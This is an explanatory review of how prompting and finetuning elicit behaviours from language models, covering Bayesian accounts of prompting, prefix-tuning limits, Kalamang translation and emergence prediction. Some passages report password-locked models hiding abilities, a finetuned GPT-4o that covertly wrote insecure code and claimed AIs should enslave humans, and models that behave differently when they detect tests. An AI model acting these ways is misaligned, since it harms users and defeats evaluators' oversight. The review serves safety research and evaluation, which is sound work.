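# When prompting or finetuning can elicit a target behaviour from a language model

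## What it means to elicit a behaviour from a language model

A language model is a computer program that uses a large neural network to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly parts of the network influence one another. Developers set the weights mostly through pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that came next in the text.

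A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, so it may follow a user's question with more questions, as some web pages do, instead of an answer. Eliciting a behaviour means bringing it out of a model that already has the capabilities the behaviour requires. Prompting does this by changing the model's input without changing its weights. A prompt can include instructions and in-context examples, which are a few solved cases of the task placed before the case to solve. Finetuning changes the weights through further training. Finetuning on demonstrations uses inputs paired with good outputs and makes those outputs more probable. In finetuning on rewards, the model generates outputs, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, often with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

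The target behaviour is producing the right outputs on all the inputs a person cares about, not only the ones in a test. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses adding two-digit numbers as its running example. Each pair of numbers is a query, and the model succeeds if it gives the correct sum. A prompting strategy turns the pair into text the model can read, such as "What is 23 + 34?", but the same pair could be worded in many other ways. Scores can vary a lot between wordings, so a bad result with one wording is weak evidence about what the model can do.

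### Exhibiting and possessing an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

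Harding and Sharadin illustrate the same problem with a simpler prompt. A user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but we wouldn't say it had added the numbers. They propose varying the input to test whether the model is adding. If it is, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. When the output depends on the input in this way, they say, loosely, that the model "tried" to add. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

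That test catches the 57 prompt. It does not obviously catch the dictionary, because a model with a dictionary in its prompt would translate a new French word correctly. We therefore still have to judge what counts as "reasonable", and for prompts between the translator and the dictionary, such as a page of grammar or a handful of worked examples, people can disagree about how much the prompt supplied.

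Under this definition, one successful prompt proves that a model has an ability, but failed prompts cannot prove that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues describe an ability as hidden from anyone who does not know which prompts elicit it. They cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester whose prompts gave that impression would have underestimated those models. The definition also excludes abilities that no prompt can elicit but a little finetuning could, and these matter once outsiders can access the weights.

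Honesty, unlike translation, is a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment. A single prompt under which a model tells the truth shows that it can do so, but whether it is honest depends on what it does across the prompts people use, including those where a falsehood would please them. More of a trait is not always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores responses against intervals with a lower and an upper bound, so a model can fail an item by being too risk-averse or not risk-averse enough. The same method uses instructions in the prompt to shift a model along the scale, so a model's tendencies depend partly on its prompt.

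### Elicitation and teaching

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that finetuning can improve a model. It is elicitation if training surfaces structure that the model already had but could not readily use, and teaching if training adds predictive structure that the model lacked. The two can be hard to tell apart by accuracy. When prompted without examples, a model with a latent ability can score as badly as a model without it, and training on more data can raise accuracy in both cases. The difference is in how much the model has to absorb from the training data, which the paper proposes to measure in bits.

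Another way to distinguish eliciting a behaviour from creating it is by what the model can already produce. Taken strictly, this test rules out very little, because a language model gives some probability to a vast range of token sequences. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It would eventually write any given correct answer, yet it has almost no abilities. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore consider what a model can produce in practice, with a limited budget for sampling, search and training, and call this its accessible support. They count training as elicitation if it makes outputs in the accessible support more frequent, and as "capability creation" if it adds new outputs to that support. On their account, the type of training does not determine which of the two has happened.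 Demonstrations from a stronger model can add new outputs, while reward training that stays close to the original model may only turn a rare good answer into the usual one.

These criteria mostly agree, but they can disagree when an ability appears only under a prompt that nobody knows. No realistic number of samples under ordinary prompts would produce the ability, so on Li and Liu's criterion the training that unlocks it looks like creation. On Donoway and colleagues' criterion it looks like elicitation, because the structure is already in the weights and training has little to add. Their criterion seems better for questions of safety, because it bears on how easily somebody else could unlock the ability.

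Researchers disagree about how much of finetuning is elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) claims that pretrained models have already learned the relevant abilities and that later training "in fact does not add much". Li and Liu's cases of search, tool use and demonstrations from stronger models give reason to doubt that this is true everywhere. Usage of the term also varies. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts giving a model a Python interpreter as elicitation, along with generating many answers and keeping the best. Choosing among a model's own answers fits the narrower sense of the term well enough, but giving it an interpreter is closer to the dictionary sense.

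### The two conditions

A prompt or finetuning can elicit a target behaviour only if the model can produce it and the prompt or training data distinguishes it from other behaviours. A prompt whose only example is that 2 and 2 give 4 fails the second condition, even for a model with perfect arithmetic, because addition and multiplication both fit the example.

Translating Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists have only recently documented, is an example of a behaviour that a language model could not perform well without help. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) treats Kalamang as a language that models had not seen in pretraining. Without help, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang and 13 into English, on a measure of how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with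 a reference translation. Adding a small selection of translated sentence pairs to the prompt raised the scores to 39 and 33. Adding a whole grammar book also helped, but almost all of the gain came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) finetuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to translate several little-documented languages, using a similar letter-overlap score as the reward and varying the prompt. When the prompt included dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages, the reward rose to 68 out of 100. When it contained only the instruction to translate, the reward levelled off near 29 within about 50 steps, close to the untrained model's score. On translation into English from Kalamang, a language kept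 out of the training, the model trained and tested with the full prompt scored 38, and the one with only the instruction scored 20. Even the 20 overstates how well the model translated, because unrelated English text shares some letters with any English reference translation. For a sentence that means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", a reward-trained model without the reference material produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound".

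The plateau is the more informative result because it concerns the languages the reward was meant to improve. A reward can only favour some of the model's outputs over others, and a model that has never seen the words produces almost no good translations to favour. The successful run elicited skill in using a dictionary and examples, not knowledge of Kalamang, which has to come from data. When Aycock and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 1,200 translated sentences from the grammar book, it scored 18.5 into Kalamang with no examples in the prompt, against 2.7 for the standard instruction-following version. This finetuning taught the model some Kalamang rather than eliciting an existing ability, but with so little data its translations remained poor. A model that had seen Kalamang texts in pretraining would start with some knowledge of the language.

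In the other kind of failure, the model learns to do what the trainer wants but also picks up behaviour the trainer did not intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it recommended harmful or illegal acts and asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

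A control experiment suggests why. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for instance for teaching. This model did not show similar misalignment. Slipping flawed code to a user who has not asked for it fits both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to act against the user. Supplying flawed code that the user requested fits the broad rule badly. Betley and colleagues similarly hypothesise that the intent the examples seem to express matters as well as their content. The model trained on unrequested flaws did not fully adopt the broad rule, since most of its answers to the unrelated questions were not misaligned. Still, another 6,000 examples of the same sort would have fitted both rules just as well. In causal statistics, the formal notion for this is identification, which means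 that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer.

The Kalamang failure is easier to notice than the insecure-code one because the model gets a low score on the task it was meant to do. The insecure-code model does well on held-out coding tasks, so a trainer who checked only those tasks would call the finetuning a success.

### Why it matters

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before deciding how to release them. If the testers elicit these abilities badly, they underestimate the danger. The AI Security Institute's protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Eliciting a latent ability also takes few resources, as Donoway and colleagues point out, so people with few resources may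 succeed where the testers failed. Models may also perform differently under test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the method is known to find abilities the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues test elicitation methods on password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

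The question also matters when people want to use a model for work they cannot check. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, gives the example of advice on designing experiments, where feedback arrives only after somebody has run the experiment. Trainers commonly rely on human judgements, or on a second model trained to imitate them. If the judges make systematic mistakes, their labels fit the rule "give the approved answer" better than "give the correct answer", because the two rules differ exactly where the judges are wrong.

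One hope is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only needs to bring it out and can do so without human labels. The agenda describes a method that looks for labels that predict one another well and are free of contradictions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that training without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. This is encouraging about how widely such training can work, but less so about whether it picks out the truth, because a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

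## How a prompt selects a behaviour the model has already learned

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so it can only bring out behaviour that the existing weights make possible. One well-developed account treats prompting as Bayesian conditioning, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of source, such as recipes, court rulings and chess commentaries, and a model predicts the next word better if it takes into account the kind of text it is continuing. On this account, each kind of source is a task, the mix of tasks in the training text is the pretraining distribution, and a prompt is evidence about which task the text belongs to. For example, a prompt that opens with a list of ingredients makes a recipe more probable and a court ruling less probable.

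### A model as a mixture of tasks

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, put the account in mathematical form. Write τ for a task and P(τ) for its share of the pretraining distribution. The best prediction of the next token is then an average over tasks:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far)

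The first factor is the correct prediction if the task is certainly τ. The second is the weight on τ given the text, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(text so far | τ) × P(τ). Text that is far more probable under one task than under the others therefore moves nearly all the weight to that task. When tasks vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

A language model can learn to approximate this formula through pretraining, without anyone programming it in. Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, a model's log loss exceeds the formula's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are that is zero only when they are identical. So a network that is flexible enough and trains for long enough ends up with almost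 the same predictions as the formula. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that real models may fall short of this, because their size and data are limited, their training is imperfect and some prompts look nothing like the training text.

Coin flips illustrate the formula. Suppose the pretraining data are sequences of flips, each from a coin with its own probability of heads, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each coin is a task. After h heads in n flips, the formula gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads.

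Suppose we want the model to behave like a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prefix (text placed before the input) of 8 flips with 1 head, the model predicts heads with probability 2/10. But if the next flip is a head, the prediction rises to 3/11, or about 0.27, because each new flip still counts as evidence about which coin this is. A prefix of 998 flips with 199 heads also gives 0.2, but one more head raises it only to 201/1001, or about 0.2008. Both prefixes give the right first prediction, but the long one keeps later predictions much closer to 20%.

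### When a suitable prompt exists

Genewein and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a prompt to work in the ideal case. The target has to be a single task τ*, and that task must have had nonzero weight in pretraining:

P_target(τ*) = 1 and P_pretraining(τ*) > 0

If both conditions hold, some sequence of ordinary tokens, perhaps a long one, concentrates the weight on τ* and makes the predictions close to optimal. When the coins' biases are spread evenly over a range, the target's bias must lie within that range. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2 qualifies if the range includes 0.2, even if no training sequence came from such a coin.

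The condition guarantees that a prompt exists, but the best prompt may look nothing like the task. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) consider a model pretrained on flips from only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7. If the target is the 0.7 coin, the best prompt is all heads, rather than the more obvious run of flips with 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375, so five heads raise the odds by a factor of about 525, while ten flips with seven heads raise them by only about 340. On a model pretrained on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same five heads would push the predicted probability of heads to 6/7, far above the target. Choosing between these prompts therefore requires knowing the pretraining distribution, which is usually unknown for large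 language models.

Automated search for the prompt does not fully solve this. Wenliang and colleagues tried every short prefix and scored each on a finite sample from the task. The best prefix often changed from sample to sample, and a larger sample did not always help. In a task of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, the best sequences the search found worked better as prompts than an expert player's demonstrations.

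Finding a good prompt can also be computationally hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens. It proves that deciding whether a given model has a prompt of manageable length that brings its loss on a given task below a threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built model, so it concerns the worst case, and people do find useful prompts for trained models. Two other results in the paper are closer to practice. A prompt that does well on a sample of questions can be relied on for the rest only if the sample is large relative to the prompt's length. And a prompt much longer than the task will, with high probability, make the model give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token.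 We wanted later flips to have little effect in the coin example, but a translator this insensitive to its input would be useless.

### When no prompt is enough

Genewein and colleagues describe two cases in which prompting can fail however good the prompt is. In one, the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose every sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and moves to 0.68 after a single head, because a head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the other. Prompting the model with 50 heads and 50 tails also gives a first prediction of 0.5, but it concentrates the weight on fair coins, so a further head moves the prediction only to 0.505. Leaving out the prefix works better, but the model then allows for coins of every bias. After 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 0.67,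 while the ideal predictor gives almost 0.80.

No other prefix produces a mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 either. If the pretraining coins are evenly spread, the weights after any sequence of flips have a single peak, with variance at most 1/(4n) after n flips, but this mixture needs two peaks. A prefix can produce a mixture in some cases, such as when pretraining used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, and the prefix contains equal numbers of heads and tails. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats its prefix as a program for computing whatever mixture the user wants, though they call this artificial. An instruction in English is arguably a little like such a program, since people can write that each of the following letters is in either French or German, and pretraining text includes many descriptions of what comes next. Coin flips can't describe a mixture, so the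 limit on mixtures seems a better guide to prompts made of examples than to prompts made of instructions.

The other case is a substantially new task, which had no weight in pretraining and requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for the largest models, whose pretraining distribution is known only implicitly.

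### Testing prefixes against weight changes

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues pretrained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins with evenly spread biases. They used a transformer, the network type behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads its input one step at a time. They then adapted each network to the single 0.2 coin or to the two-coin mixture, either with a prefix or by changing its weights. They scored the networks by regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows which coin produced the sequence.

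Genewein and colleagues tested both hard and soft prefixes. A hard prefix consists of real tokens, and they tried every sequence of six flips. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prefix replaces the embeddings of real tokens with numbers chosen by gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts weights. They compared three kinds of soft prefix, and the strongest was soft prompting, which puts the numbers directly into the embedding space.

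For the single coin, soft prompting reached the theoretical optimum in both networks, and no other prefix method did. Under the simple rule, six real flips fall short because they give a prediction of 1/8 with no heads or 2/8 with one head, and the next flips change that prediction again. Most methods that change the weights also did very well.

For the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum, although soft prompting improved on the unadapted network. Lengthening the soft prefixes from 6 to 25 positions brought marginal gains at most. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer. LoRA is a form of finetuning that saves resources by training only a small correction added to the weights. Weight changes succeed here because they alter how the network updates its predictions as it processes the input, whereas a prefix only changes where that updating starts.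 However, weight changes alter the network permanently and sometimes generalise less well than learning from a prompt.

Soft prefixes don't fit neatly into the Bayesian account, because the network's pretraining data contained no such inputs. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompting on an untrained transformer with random weights. The transformer came close to optimal performance on the two-coin mixture, though its performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. An untrained transformer has learned nothing about coins, so a soft prefix that makes it predict flips well must be supplying much of the solution. Soft prompting is therefore a poor test of whether a model already has an ability, as is a prompt that includes a dictionary.

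### How examples point to a task

Many prompts for language models consist of a series of solved examples, which is unusual in ordinary text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies often give a person's name and then their nationality, so the examples are evidence of that pattern. But biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. These jumps are improbable even under the right task, so they add noise to the evidence.

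Xie and colleagues work out how much noise is tolerable. In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden concept, which plays the part of the task and determines how the text moves from one state to the next. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples, and let each example be k tokens long. The examples make θ* distinguishable if, for every other concept θ,

Σ_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

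Here KL_j measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for the j-th token of an example. The ε terms bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter, such as a line break, between examples. When the condition holds, the weight on every rival concept shrinks towards zero relative to the weight on θ* as examples accumulate, and the model's answers approach the best possible accuracy. Longer examples help because they add terms only to the left side of the condition. An example's input counts as evidence as well as its answer. Concepts that are too similar to satisfy the condition also make similar predictions, so confusing them does less harm.

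The theorem assumes that θ* was among the concepts in pretraining. To see what happens when it was not, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. When the prompts used those five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Learning from examples failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when all the pretraining text came from one concept, so the network never had to infer which concept applied. Even for concepts from pretraining, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

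### What a prefix can change inside the network

The Bayesian account describes a model's predictions but not how the network produces them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, find a similar limit by analysing attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. At each position i, an attention layer averages information from the positions j, using weights A_ij that depend on the contents of both positions.

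Petrov and colleagues analyse prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at the start of every layer, not only at the input. Prefix-tuning can do anything that a text prompt or an ordinary soft prompt can, so its limits also apply to them. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that performance dropped sharply when only the input vectors were trainable, and that longer prefixes helped only up to about 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text.

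Suppose that a prefix of one vector takes a share a_i of the attention at position i. The attention on the rest of the text becomes

A_ij(new) = A_ij × (1 − a_i)

All the other positions lose the same proportion of attention, so their relative weights don't change. If "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can make it attend more to another word in the sentence. The layer's output changes from t_i to

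t_i(new) = a_i × v + (1 − a_i) × t_i

where v is a fixed vector that comes from the prefix. The prefix pushes the output in one direction, and the text affects only how hard it pushes. Finetuning can change the attention weights themselves.

Petrov and colleagues trained very small transformers on lists of digits to test what such a push can achieve. One learned to sort lists into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Finetuning all its weights taught it to sort into descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix they could train scored 0%. The original network attended first to the smallest digits, and the prefix could not reverse that. Another network learned four tasks in pretraining: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. With nothing in the input to show which task applied, it did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix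 raised accuracy on any chosen task to between 90% and 98% by selecting among the tasks the network had learned, as the Bayesian account describes.

Prefixes could also combine skills. A larger network pretrained on the same four tasks had never been trained to sort a list and then add one to each digit, but a prefix brought it to 93% accuracy. The best prefix reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list. In a smaller network with the same pretraining, LoRA learned this counting task to 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%, so the number of trainable values does not explain the prefix's failure.

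It is less clear how far this applies to large models. The equations hold for a single layer. In a deep network, a prefix's effect on one layer changes the inputs to the next, so it can alter attention there, though less freely than finetuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention is not the reason for the poor performance. The equations allow some of that change, since a longer prefix takes attention away from the text, but the result is still evidence against the single-layer argument as the whole explanation. Petrov and colleagues also mention their later proof that prefixes can make a transformer with certain specially chosen weights approximate any sequence-to-sequence function. What a prefix can do therefore depends on the weights the model learned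 in pretraining.

Their prediction about languages shows the same difficulty. They expected that in-context learning would probably fail to translate into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues got better results than that for Kalamang, perhaps because pretraining on other languages had already taught the model to use translated sentences in a prompt.

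### Solving tasks that pretraining did not contain

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a sharper exception to the mixture formula. They trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and each example paired an input x with an output y = w·x plus random noise. After up to 16 examples of one task, the transformer had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers varied the number of different lists w used in pretraining, then tested the transformers on lists outside that set.

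They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The mixture formula, applied to the pretraining tasks, averages their lists according to how well each fits the examples, and gives no weight to any other list. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, is optimal when w can be any list drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the networks behaved like the mixture formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, further training on the same tasks brought the networks closer to ridge regression instead of the mixture formula, and they solved new tasks about as well as possible.

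According to the mixture formula, this should not happen, because the new lists had zero weight in pretraining. The networks learned a general procedure for regression, even though following the formula would have given them a slightly lower pretraining loss. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but over a broader range of possible tasks, so a prompt can still be described as shifting weight between tasks. However, the result contradicts the assumption that the weights match the pretraining data. A list of the tasks in the training data can therefore understate what a prompt will bring out.

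In this exception, every new task was still a linear regression with eight numbers, so the result gives no reason to expect that a prompt could elicit a different kind of function. It does not necessarily conflict with the failures on new concepts that Xie and colleagues found, because their networks were pretrained on only five concepts, although the two settings also differ in other ways.

There is also direct evidence that large language models are not strictly Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means its current prediction equals the probability-weighted average of its possible next predictions. For instance, after 1 head in 8 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.2. After the next flip, it will move to 3/11 with probability 0.2 or to 2/11 with probability 0.8, which averages to 0.2. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work showing that language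 models violate this property on data where the order of observations carries no information. The mixture formula is therefore best treated as an approximation, useful for predicting which way a prompt will push a model but less reliable for predicting exactly how far.

### Conditions for inferring the task

Even when a suitable prompt exists, the person writing it has to convey what they want. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, model a prompt as a message about a task that the user knows and the system does not. The system first interprets the message, perhaps shortening or rewriting it, and then acts on the result. For the system to do what the user wants, they set four conditions:

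- Objective alignment: for every task and input, the user and the system have the same ideal distribution of outputs.
- Task representability: for every task, some prompt makes the system's predictions match those that are ideal for that task.
- Task identifiability: the prompt settles which task the user has in mind. In information theory, this is I(Θ; C) = H(Θ), where H(Θ) is the uncertainty about the task Θ before reading the prompt C, and I(Θ; C) is how much of it the prompt removes.
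- Information preservation under rewriting: the system's internal version of the prompt, Z, keeps everything the prompt conveyed about the task, so I(Θ; Z) = I(Θ; C).

Mguni and colleagues illustrate a failure of identifiability with a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The true severity and the right treatment vary continuously as severity goes from 0 to 1, but all severities within a band of width 0.1 produce the same report. At best, the system can aim for the middle of the band. Its average error, measured as KL divergence, is then 1/(2400σ²), where σ² is the natural variation in the outcome. Neither a larger model nor more training data can reduce this error.

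They prove a general version for K equally likely tasks that are different enough for any single response to two of them to cost at least δ on average. If at most B bits of information about the task get through, the average error across all tasks is at least

α × δ × (1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K)

whenever this is positive, where α is the share of these K tasks among all the tasks users bring. With 1,024 such tasks and 4 bits, the minimum is half of α × δ. Ordinary language can usually carry much more than a ten-point scale, and the patient could always write 7.3 instead of 7. For most prompts, the shortage of information probably comes from what the user left out or never knew, and a clarifying question could recover some of it.

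Clearer wording helps less with a failure of objective alignment. In another of their examples, a clinician asks for the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety rule caps the probability the system may give in certain contexts. For a patient whose true risk is above the cap, the answer will be too low even if the system understands the request perfectly. A different prompt helps only if it puts the system in a context where the cap doesn't apply.

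## What pretraining must have put into the model

Even a prompt that conveys a task perfectly will fail if the model lacks the knowledge the task requires. Most of that knowledge has to come from pretraining. The model also has to store it in a form it can use to answer questions, because a model can reproduce a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

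When a model trained on web text answers a factual question, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the fact from an article or memorised the answer to a similar question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person's six-sentence biography gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in that order, with the wording of each sentence drawn from about 50 templates.

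Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small transformers on the biographies alone. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of these held-out people but not on any questions about them.

The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After finetuning, they could also answer nearly all the training questions. But they averaged only 9.7% accuracy on held-out people, and more than half of that came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. Larger models, longer pretraining and many different finetuning settings did not solve the problem. Forgetting does not explain the failure, because LoRA, which changes the pretrained weights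 very little, did only slightly better than full finetuning.

Changing the pretraining text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Repetition alone cannot explain this, since the models that failed had been trained on each biography hundreds of times. An unusual order does not help by itself either. Accuracy was 4.4% with a single biography per person in a random order.

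Allen-Zhu and Li looked for where the models stored the facts using probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal values at one position in the text. In models that had read one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. These models had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the earlier facts together instead of from the person's name. In models that had read five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text stated any of them, presumably because the name was then the only cue that reliably came before each fact. The accuracy of a probe given only the name also predicted quite closely how well finetuning would work.

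So the employer was stored in the weights, but the model did not retrieve it when the question contained only the name. In principle, a model could recite the biography from the beginning and read off the answer, but finetuning on short answers doesn't train it to do this.

The timing of the questions mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. However, questions made up about 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining text.

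### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

A model can also have an ability before ordinary prompts can bring it out. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small diffusion models, which generate images. The researchers trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. The prompt was a list of numbers giving the colour and size.

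At first the models produced something close to one of the classes they had seen. After about 8,000 training steps, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time, while others still failed. But two interventions worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One changed the network's internal values along the directions representing colour and size. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. Neither worked earlier in training, so the interventions were not supplying the whole ability.

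Park and colleagues also put the finished network's prompt-processing part into earlier versions of the network. These combinations also began to work at around step 6,000. They conclude that training after that point mostly connected the prompt to concepts the network could already manipulate. In the terms used earlier, the models possessed the ability before they exhibited it, at least if we count an exaggerated colour as a reasonable prompt. With photographs of faces, ordinary prompts for women in hats still failed after two million steps, though changing the model's internal values produced these images.

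How quickly a model learns a concept depends on its "concept signal":

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

where G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image. The signal measures how much the image changes when concept i changes. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between red and blue, the models learned colour faster.

Vague captions had the opposite effect. As Park and colleagues removed the colour from more of the captions for red triangles, requests for blue triangles produced purple ones and eventually red ones. With half of these colour labels missing, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, but exaggerated prompts succeeded after about 1,000. These models had only a few concepts to learn. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general, which would include language models, acquire abilities in the same two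 stages.

### Finetuning as a preview of larger models

There is evidence that finetuning can reveal how close a language model is to gaining an ability. On some tasks, prompted models score no better than chance until pretraining reduces their loss below a certain level, and then accuracy climbs. Researchers call this emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning on a task moves this threshold towards weaker models, and that more finetuning data moves it further.

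They described accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability emerges, A is how steeply accuracy then rises and B is the accuracy before emergence. Since a lower loss means a stronger model, a higher E means that weaker models can do the task. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

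Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the results of many finetuning runs. Setting D to the few examples in a prompt then predicts when a model will do the task through prompting alone.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to a model with 3 billion parameters (weights), using versions saved during pretraining that scored at or near chance when prompted. They checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four standard tests, including general knowledge and school mathematics, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. On two of the tests, the method worked with models trained on as little as about a quarter of the compute at which the ability emerges, and on the other two it needed about half. For a harder programming test, on which the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of problems, the method predicted that the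 ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters. They had no model of that size to check this on.

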